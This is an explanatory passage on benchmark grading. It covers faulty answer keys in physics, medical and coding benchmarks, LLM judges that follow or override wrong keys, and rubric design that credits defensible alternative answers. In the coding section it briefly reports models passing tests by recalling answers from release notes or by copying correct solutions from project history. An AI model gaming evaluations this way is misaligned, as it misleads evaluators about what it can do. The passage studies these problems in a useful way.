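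After the physicists dropped the 86 faulty questions, the model's average score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. Dropping questions the model failed would raise its score even if its answers to them were wrong. It originally earned the equivalent of about 96 questions out of 202. If none of that credit came from the 86 dropped questions, its score on the remaining 116 would be 82%. Ansari and colleagues say that the model was often right when the reference answer was wrong, but the rise in the score doesn't show how often. They also did not review 104 of the remaining questions, where the model could have gained undeserved marks by matching a wrong key.

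Their results on CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 problems about the physics of solids and liquids, are better evidence. The physicists reviewed every question, whatever the model had answered. They repaired 29 questions and dropped only one, and the score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%, which is too much for the dropped question to explain. Repairs can make a question easier, but the physicists tried to add only what a reader needed to reach a single answer.

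### Tests that reject working code

SWE-bench Verified is a programming benchmark of 500 tasks from real problem reports in open-source Python projects. The AI sees the report and the code, and its solution must pass all the tests, which it can't see. Three experts checked each task before OpenAI released the set in 2024, and Epoch AI once estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks were flawed.

For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that an older model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or 82 tasks:

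- In 49 tasks, the tests demanded a particular way of writing the solution. One task was about showing type information in diagrams, and its tests looked for a function called `get_annotation`. The description never mentions that name, so a working solution that used another name failed.
- In 26 tasks, the tests checked for things that the description left out. One description covered a single bug in a function that solves equations, but the tests also covered two other bugs.
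- The other seven had a mixture of faults.

In the first two groups, an AI can meet every requirement in the description and still fail. The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that were difficult for a model. If none of the other 362 tasks had a fault, the rate for the whole benchmark would be 16%, still well above the earlier estimate.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark partly because its model GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one task, the tests required a parameter name that the description didn't give, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the name from the software's release notes. An AI that passes a test it could not reasonably have been expected to pass may be relying on memory rather than skill.

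OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement but withdrew that advice in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit behind the decision. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. A researcher working with AI agents judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and a separate review with five engineers per task put the number at 249 (34.1%). The engineers formed their own view from the task, tests and reference solution before seeing the filter's analysis. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

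But a task can be broken without its tests rejecting good work. The best models had passed 80.3% of the tasks, or about 587. Since 482 tasks were outside the engineers' 249, a model with that score must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Some broken tasks are difficult but possible to pass, and others are too easy. For 9.4% of the benchmark, about 69 tasks, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete solution could pass. Models could also cheat. According to The Decoder, the analytics firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied the correct solution from a project's history.

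### Answers marked right that experts would reject

In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, looked for the opposite error, wrong answers marked right. Four maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written code changes, without knowing whether a human or an AI had written them, and said whether they would accept each one. They would not have accepted about half of the changes that had passed the tests, even after an adjustment for inconsistent reviewing.

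To make the adjustment, METR also gave the reviewers 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted. The reviewers approved only 68% of these, so an AI whose changes they approved 34% of the time would get an adjusted score of 50%. On average, the models' adjusted scores were 24 percentage points below their scores on the tests.

The reviewers rejected some changes because they didn't solve the problem or broke other code, and those should not have passed. They rejected others for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions. Such a change deserves to pass if the score is meant to show whether the AI can fix a bug, but not if it is meant to show whether a project could use the work as it stands. The AI also had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally get comments and revise. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

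METR also checked for strict errors and found few. Maintainers reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and the tests had rejected valid work on only one problem. This may not contradict OpenAI's finding, because the two samples were very different. OpenAI picked tasks that a capable model kept failing, which is where faulty tests should be concentrated. METR's sample was not limited to such tasks, and its models included weaker ones that probably failed mostly through their own mistakes, as in the first row of the table above. OpenAI also asked whether a test could reject a good solution, while METR asked whether it had. With only 27 problems, METR's true rate could be as high as nearly 20%.

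An answer can also match the key when the method behind it is invalid. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), experts with doctorates reviewed 300 solutions by leading models and judged that the model had taken an illegitimate shortcut in 45.9% of the mathematics solutions, 33.0% of the chemistry solutions and 26.5% of the physics solutions. The final answer may well be correct in these cases, so the key isn't wrong, but the mark overstates what the model can do.

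### Which kinds of mismatch the audits found

Two of the audits give enough detail to sort their findings by the five causes of a mismatch. The physics audit by Ansari and colleagues includes 250 rejected questions from HLE and three other benchmarks. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) checked the keys of medical exam questions and upheld 125 objections.

| Cause | Physics (250 questions) | Medicine (125 objections) |
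|---|---|---|
| The answer is wrong | 12 | Not counted |
| The key or question is faulty | 143 | 22 wrong keys, 63 ambiguous or flawed questions |
| The key is outdated | Not counted separately | 3 |
| Same answer in other words | 95 | Does not arise with lettered options |
| Both answers are defensible | Not counted separately | 37 |

Most of the 95 grading mistakes in physics came from automatic rules that compare formulas. In one problem, the model gave the tension in a rope as P/(3√6) and the reference answer was (√6/18)P. The two are equal, but the model got zero. Truong's *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* gives a simpler example, a grader that rejects "4.00" because the key has "4".

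The wrong keys in MMLU belong in the second row, and FrontierMath's errors probably do too. Software tests that accept only one way of writing the code are harder to classify. The AI's solution is the same answer in other words if it differs only in the name of a function, but a defensible alternative if it solves the problem with a different design.

Some of the "faulty" physics questions also seem to have defensible alternative answers. One asked for the energy of a magnetic system without stating which of two standard conventions to use, and the results differ by a factor of four. A physicist could defend either answer. The auditors fixed the question by stating the convention, just as adding "under the 2025 US guideline" would fix the question about 135/85. They classed the omission as a fault in the benchmark, so anyone counting defensible alternatives from the published totals would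 miss this case.

The 37 medical cases are the only ones in these audits explicitly counted as defensible alternatives, and they outnumber the wrong keys. Nananukul and Kejriwal reviewed 612 exam questions: 107 that all twelve of their models had missed, 445 on which the four best models disagreed, and 60 that every model had answered correctly. The auditor saw the question, the options and the key, but not the models' answers, and it chose its own answer before judging the key. A second reviewer, told to defend the key, re-examined all 136 objections and upheld 125. The auditor objected to none of the 60 questions that every model had answered correctly, so it was at least not objecting at random.

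However, the auditor was an AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, and no clinician has confirmed its verdicts. It may share other models' blind spots, and may call an answer "equally defensible" that a specialist would reject. Of the 37 cases, 15 were on questions that divided the leading models, so a search for questions where those models all disagreed with the key would have missed them. Exam questions are meant to have one best answer, so open-ended tasks, such as writing a treatment plan or a legal opinion, probably have more defensible alternatives, but none of these audits had practising doctors or lawyers count them.

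To count how often defensible answers are marked wrong, auditors would need to change their question. Most ask only whether the key is wrong, as Indian courts do with exam keys. For the patient at 135/85, such an audit would uphold "start medication" and leave "no medication yet" marked wrong. The auditors would learn more by showing the expert both answers and asking, separately for each, whether a competent colleague could give it.

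## What graders do when an answer departs from the reference

An LLM judge usually marks the AI's answer first. An auditor may later show an expert both answers, but in most cases nobody checks the mark. So if the AI answers "no medication yet" and the key has "start medication", whether the AI gets credit depends largely on how the judge handles the difference.

### What the judge receives and returns

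The judge normally receives the question, the reference answer or rubric, the answer to mark, and instructions. It returns a verdict or a mark, often with a short reason. In *BenGER*, the benchmark of German case solutions, the judge reads the case, the reference solution and the candidate's solution in that order. It then scores the candidate's solution on ten qualities worth 100 points in total, from the correctness of the result (20 points) to formal correctness (2 points). For short factual questions, many judges return only "correct" or "incorrect".

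A judge also has knowledge from its training, which presumably includes both the American and the European guidelines on blood pressure. It can go wrong by treating every difference from the key as an error, by replacing the key with its own view, or by accepting only the majority view among experts when a minority view is also sound.

### Treating a difference as an error

This failure is easiest to measure on short factual questions, because people can look up the answers. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) used 998 answers that five AI systems had given to general-knowledge questions. An existing dataset labelled each answer correct or incorrect depending on whether it agreed with a list of reference answers. Two people then checked 400 of the answers against the facts without seeing the references, and a third settled their disagreements.

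About 30% of the answers labelled incorrect were factually correct, while only about 4% of those labelled correct were wrong. If the same rates held for an AI that matched the references on 50 of 100 questions, about 63 of its answers would be correct, including 48 of the 50 that matched and 15 of the 50 that didn't.

One question asked for the largest city in Ohio. The outdated key still listed Cleveland, so the correct answer, "Columbus", was marked wrong. Another asked where in Australia the comic character Dame Edna Everage comes from. The key listed only Moonee Ponds, a suburb of Melbourne, so the less precise answer "Melbourne" was marked wrong. Neither example involves a professional opinion, so the 30% is not an estimate of how often sound professional opinions lose marks.

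LLM judges that saw only the references made the same kind of mistake. On average, three such judges withheld 16% to 20% of the credit that correct answers deserved and gave incorrect answers 3% to 7% of full credit. This was partly because two of the three prompts told the judge to accept "true alternative answers" but also to use only the supplied evidence, which was just the reference list.

Some graders can also answer "cannot judge" instead of giving a mark. In tests of four earlier graders, 79% to 89% of the answers that received this verdict were correct, although each grader used it on only 9 to 28 answers. A benchmark that counts "cannot judge" as zero therefore probably marks more correct answers as wrong.

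### Looking for independent facts

Feng and colleagues built a grader called FactForm, which trusts a match with the references and looks elsewhere when there is none:

1. A language model searches Wikipedia using only the question and writes a short factual note.
2. The judge compares the answer with the references. A match earns full credit, whatever the note contains.
3. If the answer doesn't match, the note decides. The answer earns full credit if the note supports it and none if the note contradicts it.
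4. If the note doesn't settle the matter and the answer differs from every reference, the judge uses its own knowledge. It gives 0.75 if it considers the answer correct, 0.5 if it is unsure and 0 if it considers the answer incorrect.

A false statement about the thing asked cuts the score to a quarter, even if the answer matches the reference. The judge's own estimate of whether the answer is correct makes up a tenth of the final score.

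The search leaves out the AI's answer because a search for "Dame Edna Melbourne" would tend to find pages that mention Melbourne, whether or not it was the right answer.

FactForm withheld 8% of the credit due to correct answers, about half as much as the best of the three ordinary judges. It gave incorrect answers 7% of full credit, as much as the most lenient of those judges. In one case, the question asked which number on the Beaufort wind scale means a gale. The key was 8 and the AI answered 9, but FactForm gave the answer nearly full credit because a loosely worded note described a gale as covering both.

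The extra steps aren't always worth it. A simple right-or-wrong judge was more accurate on answers that the dataset labelled correct, and it cost about a quarter as much. FactForm's advantage also depended on the judging model. With GPT-6.1 Terra, FactForm made no fewer errors than the ordinary judges on the 285 answers that all of them scored, although these were the less contested ones.

Nobody has tested FactForm on professional judgement. Its instructions call for a note that lists every acceptable answer and mentions any disagreement between sources. For the patient at 135/85, a good search might find both guidelines, and "no medication yet" would then earn credit. If the search found only the American guideline, the note would contradict the answer and the AI would lose the mark again.

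### How wrong marks can reverse a choice

Developers also use marks to decide when an AI should answer. Suppose an AI states its confidence in each answer and withholds the answer when that confidence is below 0.8. Its developers can use the stated confidence as it is or adjust it with a formula. They keep whichever version has the lowest Brier score, the average squared gap between the confidence and the mark (1 for right, 0 for wrong).

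In an example from Feng and colleagues, the AI gave a correct answer with a confidence of 1.00, which the formula lowered to 0.72. Exact matching gave the answer a mark of 0 because its wording differed from the reference. The squared gap between confidence and mark is then 1 for the stated confidence and 0.72² = 0.52 for the adjusted one, so the adjusted confidence looks better. With the correct mark of 1, the squared gaps would be 0 and 0.28² = 0.08, and the stated confidence would be better. Whenever a grader marks a correct answer wrong, this measure favours the less confident version.

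In their pilot study, exact matching rejected 48 of 115 correct answers and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. The versions the researchers selected beat the stated confidence by 0.239 Brier points when judged by those marks, but were 0.103 points worse when judged by human marks on the same 141 answers. With a threshold of 0.8, they would have suppressed 57 more correct answers per 100 than the stated confidence, and only 8 more wrong ones.

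When the researchers repeated the test on new questions, the disadvantage under human marks shrank to 0.017 points, which could be due to chance. So only one small sample supports the reversal well, but the arithmetic behind it applies to any answer key whose errors are mostly sound answers marked wrong.

### Replacing the key with the judge's own view

A judge that ignores the key can do just as much damage. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) replaced reference answers with wrong ones to see whether judges would still follow them. In one question, the altered key named Bing Russell instead of Shere Khan as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, so a judge that applied it would mark "Bing Russell" right and "Shere Khan" wrong.

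The researchers tested 13 models on four sets of questions. The table shows how often two of the models accepted each kind of answer when the altered reference was a random name or term of the same type:

| Question set | GPT-4o accepts the altered answer | GPT-5 accepts the altered answer | GPT-4o accepts the true answer | GPT-5 accepts the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open (general) | 26.8% | 98.7% | 8.3% | 7.4% |
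| SciQ (science) | 14.0% | 98.8% | 14.5% | 8.2% |
| PopQA (mostly people) | 43.3% | 99.2% | 1.5% | 0.7% |
| FreshQA (includes changing facts) | 34.6% | 98.5% | 6.0% | 8.2% |

GPT-5 almost always followed the key. GPT-4o usually rejected the answer that matched the altered key, but it usually rejected the true answer too, so its resistance to a wrong key did little to help an AI that had answered correctly. On the science questions, it accepted only about one in seven answers of either kind. In effect, GPT-4o accepted an answer only if it agreed with both the key and the model's own knowledge.

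A judge's accuracy hardly dropped when the altered reference happened to match the judge's existing beliefs. The judges could evidently do the task and had trouble only when the reference conflicted with those beliefs. Telling GPT-4o to rely solely on the reference reduced the loss of accuracy on the general questions from 37 to 23 percentage points. Asking it to reason step by step increased the loss on the science questions from 49 to 66 points.

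Random replacements are an extreme test. When Lee and colleagues instead used plausible wrong answers, such as another goalkeeper in a question about a goalkeeper, GPT-4o accepted 61% to 80% of the answers that matched them. Both positions on blood pressure are plausible, so a judge would probably override either one less often than it overrode Bing Russell.

### Obeying a wrong key

Lee and colleagues counted it as a success when a judge followed an altered key, but a Durham University study with a similar design counted it as a failure. In that study, *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues had five recent models mark 1,151 answers that GPT-3.5 had written to school and textbook physics questions. Three people had also marked the answers. The models marked each answer without a solution to refer to, with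 the true solution, and with a false one. The researchers made the false solutions by, for example, changing a sign or multiplying the result by ten.

| What the models received | Average error, as a share of the available marks |
|---|---|
| No solution | 0.127 |
| True solution | 0.083 |
| False solution | 0.316 |

Compared with having no solution, a true solution cut the error in the average of the five models' marks by about a third, while a false one made the error two and a half times as large. On five questions worth several marks each, all five models gave zero to an answer that the human markers considered fully correct.

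The models were allowed to credit a clearly correct alternative method, but they were also told to be strict and to compare the answer with the solution. Being allowed to accept another method may not help when the key contains a different result.

Even a correct solution may lead models to reject some correct answers. When the models had the solution, the number of answers that all five gave full marks but human markers had given zero fell from 13 to 2. But the number of fully correct answers that all five models gave zero rose from 9 to 12. In one such case, the answer was 9.361 yards and the textbook gave 9.4. Yeadon and colleagues suggest that a written solution gives the models a stricter template. However, three extra cases are very few, and the instruction to be strict came only with the solution, so that instruction may explain the rise.

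Disagreement between judges can reveal some of these errors. When the models marked without a solution, the 20% of answers with the most disagreement accounted for 59% of the total error, so a person could check those first. Checking for disagreement fails when every judge follows the same wrong key, because they then agree on the wrong mark. It also failed for physics essays, where greater disagreement was not associated with larger errors.

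### Siding with the majority

When experts disagree, an LLM judge can agree with most of them and still miss a sound view. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, three examiners and 26 LLM judges marked the same 15 answers from a mock Thai bar exam, all using the question, the official marking regulation and the reference answer.

The examiners split sharply over three answers to a question about a company director's authority. All three reached the right result but did not cite section 1023/1, the good-faith exception that the reference answer treated as decisive. The grading regulation gives a correct result 0 to 1 points if the reasoning is unusable and 7 to 8 if it is good, but it has no rule for a missing citation.

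| Contested answer | Examiner A | Examiner B | Examiner C | Claude 4.6 Opus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 7 | 8 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| Second | 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5.5 | 7 |
| Third | 2 | 6 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |

Of the 26 judges, 22 averaged at least 5 points on these answers, which put them in or near the range of examiners B and C. Three averaged between 4.5 and 5. None of the 26 reproduced examiner A's reading. Only GPT-5.4 Nano came close, and its marks were inconsistent (1, 0.5 and 5.5).

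The judges did not have the examiners' marks, so they did not copy the majority. Many took a middle position, treating the reasoning as "acceptable" where B and C called it good and A called it unusable. The usual way of choosing a judge, by how close its marks are to the examiners' average, would reward this. The average for the first answer is 5.3, so a judge that gives 5.5 looks almost perfect, although no examiner gave a mark between 1 and 7. A judge that marked like A would be more than four points from the average, and a benchmark's makers would probably discard it unless they compared judges with each acceptable mark separately.

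Agreement between LLM judges can also make a disputed question look settled. Over all 15 answers, chance-corrected agreement was 0.77 among the three judges in the table and 0.36 among the examiners. Without the three contested answers, it was 0.79 among the judges and 0.73 among the examiners. Nearly all of the gap between the two groups came from a point that the regulation leaves open.

This is thin evidence of a general bias, because it rests on three answers to one question and a single examiner held the minority view. All three examiners also accepted the result and disagreed only about how many marks to deduct for a missing citation. The study doesn't show what the judges would have done with a different but defensible legal argument.

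### Reaching a result by another route

*BenGER* comes closer to that case. Three reviewers marked each of 45 German case solutions without knowing who or what had written it, and the researchers compared their marks with those of an LLM judge, GPT-5.4-mini. The judge's marks were on average almost exactly as high as the reviewers', but on a typical solution the two differed by 10.8 points out of 100. The reviewers also differed widely among themselves, with the highest and lowest marks for a solution 23.9 points apart on average.

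The judge did worse on AI-written solutions than on human-written ones. Its scores for whether the result was correct had a correlation with the reviewers' scores of 0.76 on human-written solutions and 0.62 on AI-written ones. The researchers also tested whether the judge could stand in for each of five reviewers. It passed for three of them on the human-written solutions and for none on the AI-written ones. This is a problem for a benchmark because AI systems write most of the answers.

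The researchers report that the remaining disagreement mostly concerns presentation and results that a solution reached by different reasoning from the reference's. We would expect this from a judge that uses the reference as a template. But only 15 of the 45 solutions came from AI systems, and the lower correlation could have other causes. For example, the AI-written solutions may have been more alike in quality.

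Unfamiliar wording doesn't seem to be the main problem. The judge gave less credit than the human reviewers did to solutions that shared more wording with the reference, and a preference for familiar phrases would have had the opposite effect.

### Following the key or judging the answer

A judge that always obeys the key cannot recognise a valid departure from it. A judge that overrides the key is no longer applying the standard that the benchmark's makers published. Which behaviour is better depends on why the answer and the key differ:

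| Situation | Judge that obeys the key | Judge that relies on its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is wrong and the key is right | Marks it wrong, correctly | May pass it if the judge shares the mistake |
| The answer is right and the key is wrong or outdated | Makes a strict error | Can mark it right, if the judge knows better |
| Both are defensible | Makes a strict error | May favour the tradition it knows best |
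| The key sets a local rule and the answer follows it | Marks it right, correctly | May reject it for departing from general practice |

The last row could apply to the Nairobi clinics, where a judge that prefers immediate tuberculosis treatment might mark down a correct referral.

Overriding the key is also risky. If the judge and the AI have both misremembered a threshold, the key may be the only way to catch the error. Scores would be hard to compare, too, if each judge applied its own standard.

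On the other hand, a judge that follows the key perfectly adds little beyond recognising the same answer in other words. It would follow the American instruction and give "no medication yet" a zero. A rubric that accepted the European plan would avoid the conflict, but its writer would have to think of that plan in advance.

FactForm partly solves this problem, because it checks the key first and uses the judge's own knowledge only when the other sources fail. It combines everything into one score, so an answer that matched the key and one that didn't can both earn full credit. But its form records which step decided the mark. If a benchmark published that record, readers could see how many points came from matching the key and how many from outside evidence, and a cardiologist could check the source that supported "no medication yet".

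## Writing rubrics that leave room for other sound answers

If a rubric gives points for how an answer weighs the case for medication, whatever the answer then recommends, its writer doesn't have to foresee the European plan for the patient at 135/85. Nagl, whose survey of legal grading covers research up to October 2026, explains how to write such a rubric. The advice comes from law exams, where German courts already protect defensible conclusions, but much of it also suits medicine and engineering.

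Rubrics are worth improving because they make marking more consistent. In a German mock exam that Nagl cites, graders' marks spread over 5.25 points without a point scheme and 2.94 points with one. On German law exams, a grading scheme also brought GPT-5's marks closer to the human marks than a sample solution did, but the same additions made GPT-5.1's marking worse.

### Credit the argument, not the result

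The rubric for our patient gave four points for starting medication, even to an AI that had only guessed. Nagl recommends outcome-neutral criteria, which an answer can meet whichever conclusion it reaches. The four points might become:

- one for taking account of the six months of diet and exercise
- one for judging how likely the man is to develop heart disease
- one for weighing what a drug would prevent against its side effects and the burden of taking it
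- one for a recommendation that follows from these points.

A cardiologist who recommends a drug and one who advises waiting can now both earn full marks, while a recommendation alone earns nothing. Each rubric line is also a yes-or-no question, and graders agree more often on those than on partial credit. However, Nagl warns that splitting criteria more finely doesn't always help.

This approach would be a mistake where the profession agrees on the result. Under a neutral criterion, a well-written argument against treating a fifty-year-old with a confirmed blood pressure of 165/105 could earn full marks. The rubric's writer should leave the result open only where competent colleagues would disagree about it.

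### When a sound answer skips a step

Outcome-neutral criteria aren't enough when the conclusion changes what the candidate has to do next. Nagl gives the example of a four-point question A that decides whether a six-point step B arises. Suppose A asks whether an exchange of emails formed a contract, and B asks whether the seller broke it. The emails are ambiguous, so a lawyer could defend either answer to A. If there was no contract, the seller couldn't have broken it, so the analysis properly ends there.

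One candidate argues well that there was no contract and stops. Another argues equally well that there was a contract, goes on to B, and gets half of B right.

| | Points earned | Score out of 10 | Score out of the points on the candidate's own path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds no contract and stops | 4 | 40% | 4 of 4 = 100% |
| Finds a contract and continues | 4 + 3 = 7 | 70% | 7 of 10 = 70% |

Out of a total of ten points, the candidate who stops can't score above 40%, although she made no mistake. If the pass mark is 50%, she fails for choosing a defensible answer. Rescaling her total to four points gives her too much credit, because she gets a perfect score for less work than the other candidate did. It also gives anyone who finds B difficult a reason to answer "no contract".

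Arithmetic alone can't settle the right total. Nagl says that the examiner must supply a rule that gives both paths comparable chances to earn points, weighted for equal performance and not for equal length. There are several ways to do this:

- The question can ask every candidate to discuss B in case their answer to A is wrong. German exams call this a *Hilfsgutachten*, or auxiliary opinion. Both candidates can then earn all ten points.
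- The rubric can give the "no contract" path its own steps worth six points, such as whether the buyer can recover her costs on some other legal ground.
- If that path has no comparable work, the examiner can set a value for it. Counting A double would give the candidate who stops eight points out of ten, which is more than the candidate who got half of B right but less than one who got all of it right.

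An auxiliary opinion is probably the easiest solution for an AI benchmark because it adds only one sentence to the question. The eight-point rule is somewhat arbitrary, but candidates can know it in advance and the examiner can apply it to everyone.

The same method works for our patient. On a separate "no medication yet" path, the three points for naming a drug could go to a specific diet and exercise plan and to telling the man his risk is somewhat raised. The two points for a blood test could go to saying when to check his blood pressure again and what reading would change the plan. The AI gave a date for the next check but no such reading, so it would lose a point for that gap in its own plan and earn at most eight of the nine.

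The grader also has to record why a step is missing. An AI that forgot to discuss B should get "not met", while one that properly stopped at A should get "not applicable". Nagl would record both separately from "uncertain" and from a failure of the grading software. If an AI argues that there was no contract and then calculates damages as if there had been one, the grader must not choose whichever path scores higher, because the contradiction is itself a fault.

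### Errors that follow from an earlier decision

Now suppose that one of the emails plainly accepts the seller's offer, and the candidate overlooks it. Her answer "no contract" is wrong, and she loses points on A. Leaving out B is a follow-on error and shouldn't count as a second mistake, but she has written nothing about B that could earn points, so the examiner has to decide how many points she should lose in total for the wrong decision.

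If a candidate continues after a mistake, the grader should judge the later steps against the candidate's earlier decision. School exams in Britain have a similar rule for calculations, usually called "error carried forward". Suppose a physics question asks for the current through a 5-ohm resistor and then the power, and the correct answers are 2 amps and 20 watts. A pupil who calculates 3 amps loses the mark for the current, but she can still earn the marks for the power if she writes 45 watts, because 3² × 5 is 45. If she writes 15 watts, she has made a new error and loses those marks too.

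To apply this rule, a grader has to work out what answer would have been correct after the pupil's mistake, and the key doesn't contain that answer. A program can recalculate it for a physics question, but for a legal argument the grader has to imagine how a competent lawyer would have continued from a wrong premise, which is much harder.

### Answers that nobody foresaw

Even a careful examiner will miss some sound approaches when listing acceptable answers, so school mark schemes often include "any other valid response." This works reasonably well for a teacher who knows the subject and can ask a senior examiner when in doubt, but an LLM judge given the same instruction has only its own knowledge to rely on.

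Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues (2026), in *GPBAM*, give their three LLM judges a stricter version of this instruction. They tell the judges to disregard any deviation from the reference solution unless they are certain that it is legally correct and relevant. The benchmark has 81 German public-law cases from a course that prepares students for the state exam, and the reference solutions average about 7,000 words. The judges compare each AI's answer with these solutions.

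This puts the burden of proof on the unusual answer, and another part of the instructions adds to that burden. For full marks, an answer must cover every aspect of the reference solution "with the same outcome", so an AI that soundly concluded there was no contract could not get full marks, even if the judge was certain its argument was correct. It would also lose points for leaving out the later steps.

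Zubaer and colleagues checked their scale with three kinds of answers. The reference solutions scored 100, while solutions to a different case and plain copies of the facts scored 0. The check included no sound solution that differed from the reference. The best AI system averaged 76, and nobody knows how many of the 24 points it lost were for defensible alternatives. The three judges' average scores for that system ranged from 70 to 90, but their averages for each of the four weakest systems were less than five points apart. The scores are therefore least certain for the strongest answers, which are presumably also the most likely to contain a sound alternative.

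Nagl would have the judge send answers that take an unforeseen path to a human examiner, even when the judge is confident. The examiner should form a view before seeing the judge's mark, because second readers tend to move towards a mark they have already seen. If the path is sound, the examiner adds it to a new version of the rubric and regrades every answer the change affects.

Human review can take a lot of work. Nagl cites a calculus exam in which people had to mark about 70% of the items before the overall accuracy matched that of human graders. A benchmark could need far less review if unforeseen paths are rare. If 5% of 1,000 answers take one, a person has to read only 50. But the judge has to detect that the path is new. If it marks the answer wrong instead, no one will review it, so Nagl also wants the judge to flag criteria on which an answer received no credit.

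An option that takes less work is to set aside a small share of the points, such as a tenth, for sound approaches outside the rubric. A grader can award these points after writing down a reason. This helps when an answer departs from the rubric in a minor way, but in the contract example a tenth is one point, and the candidate who stops at A would still get only five out of ten.

### Errors that should fail an answer

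A rubric that accepts more answers will also accept more bad ones unless it sets limits. Law examiners use the term "cardinal error" for a mistake serious enough to fail an exam script on its own, but Nagl reports that they disagree about which mistakes qualify. If the rubric doesn't define these errors in advance, a grader who dislikes an unusual approach can treat the approach itself as a cardinal error.

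Deducting points for dangerous advice may not be enough to fail an answer. Under HealthBench's formula, an answer that earned all 50 available points and lost ten for dangerous advice would still score 80%. A separate rule could cap such answers below the pass mark.

A Polish experiment shows that an LLM judge can miss serious errors. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) had three AI models take the exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes about public contracts. To pass the written part, candidates must draft a judgment that earns at least 50 of 100 points and contains no cardinal errors. The official committee marked the models' work, and so did GPT-4o, which had the committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis.

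| Committee's mark / GPT-4o's mark | GPT-4.1 | Claude 4 Sonnet | Bielik (a Polish model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of legal provisions (30 points) | 0 / 28 | 0 / 28 | 0 / 28 |
| Analysis of the facts (30 points) | 5 / 27 | 8 / 27 | 4 / 25 |
| Style and language (10 points) | 7 / 8 | 7 / 8 | 3 / 8 |
| Total, including other criteria (100 points) | 37 / 88 | 30 / 90 | 8 / 85 |

The committee failed all three, though GPT-4o would have passed them comfortably. Among other faults, the judgments cited legal provisions that did not exist, and GPT-4.1 had "invented a problem not present in the case".

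This is especially a problem for outcome-neutral rubrics. GPT-4o's scores for style were fairly close to the committee's, at least for the two stronger models, but its scores for the use of law and the analysis of the facts were far too generous. Those two parts earn most of the points when a rubric rewards the argument. A judge that can't tell a good argument from a fluent one may therefore be too lenient more often with a better-designed rubric than with a crude one that checks only the result.

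Karp and colleagues used only three judgments and one judge, a model from 2024, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current systems. Nagl also notes that nobody tested whether a rule about cardinal errors would have caught the faults. A program can detect some of these faults without legal judgement, for example by looking up whether a cited article exists.

Another of Nagl's safeguards requires the judge to quote the passage that earns each point, and a program checks that the passage is in the answer. This prevents credit for an argument the candidate never made. It doesn't show that the argument is sound, though, and the candidate may have stated the quoted rule only to reject it.

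### Errors that the rubric does not mention

Medical rubrics have a related weakness. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) took AI answers to questions from three medical benchmarks, including HealthBench, and had a language model insert one error into a copy of each. There were 13 types of error, such as a wrong dose, a missed warning or an invented study. A judge then marked the original and the copy separately with the benchmark's own rubric.

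Ties were the most common result on all three benchmarks. On HealthBench, if each tie counts as half a win, the original beat its altered copy about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The original won most of its comparisons for only three of the 13 error types. In one example, a dose a hundred times too high made no visible difference to the score.

Twelve clinical reviewers examined 117 of the pairs, with two reviewers for each, and in about 80% of their reviews they judged that the error could change the diagnosis or treatment. They agreed strongly that wrong doses and wrong thresholds could do so, yet the rubrics were especially poor at catching both.

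The rubrics worked best when a criterion named the specific fact the error had changed. Criteria written for one question distinguished the originals from the copies better than general criteria shared across questions. A separate path for an alternative answer therefore needs criteria as specific as those on the main path. If the criteria for the medication path cover the drug, the dose and the blood test, but those for the "no medication yet" path require only "sensible follow-up", an AI can make a dangerous mistake on the second path without losing a point.

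Adding checks can also make grading too strict. When Farrow and colleagues added a criterion about invented evidence, the judge caught 90.6% of the invented studies but also frequently labeled real studies as invented, especially those published after the judge's training ended. An AI that correctly relied on a new guideline could lose marks in the same way.

The researchers also checked each claim against search results, using pairs that the rubric had scored equally. This method found roughly 78% of the inserted errors. It also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original answers, but nobody checked how many of those flags were justified.

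One of the study's examples of a threshold error changes a blood pressure target from 130/80 to 135/85. Whether this is a mistake depends on the guideline and on where the patient takes the reading.

### The missing test

Nagl found no automatic grader of legal answers that had been tested on alternative paths or follow-on errors. Farrow and colleagues tested whether medical rubrics catch unsound answers, but not whether they accept sound ones that differ from the expected answer.

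Nagl proposes taking one real answer, changing it in controlled ways, and deciding before the test how each change may affect the mark. The table applies this method to an answer that recommends medication for our patient and gives good reasons. The question now includes his ten-year risk of heart disease, which is 4%. We added the unsound look-alike to Nagl's list, modelling it on the matched pairs of Farrow and colleagues.

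| Change | Example | What should happen to the mark |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | The same advice and reasons in other words | It stays the same |
| Padding | Extra paragraphs of general facts about blood pressure | It doesn't rise |
| Missing reason | Recommends a drug without discussing his risk | It falls by the points for that reason |
| Invented authority | Cites a guideline that doesn't exist | It doesn't rise |
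| Sound alternative | Advises waiting because a drug would prevent very little at a risk of 4% | It keeps its credit |
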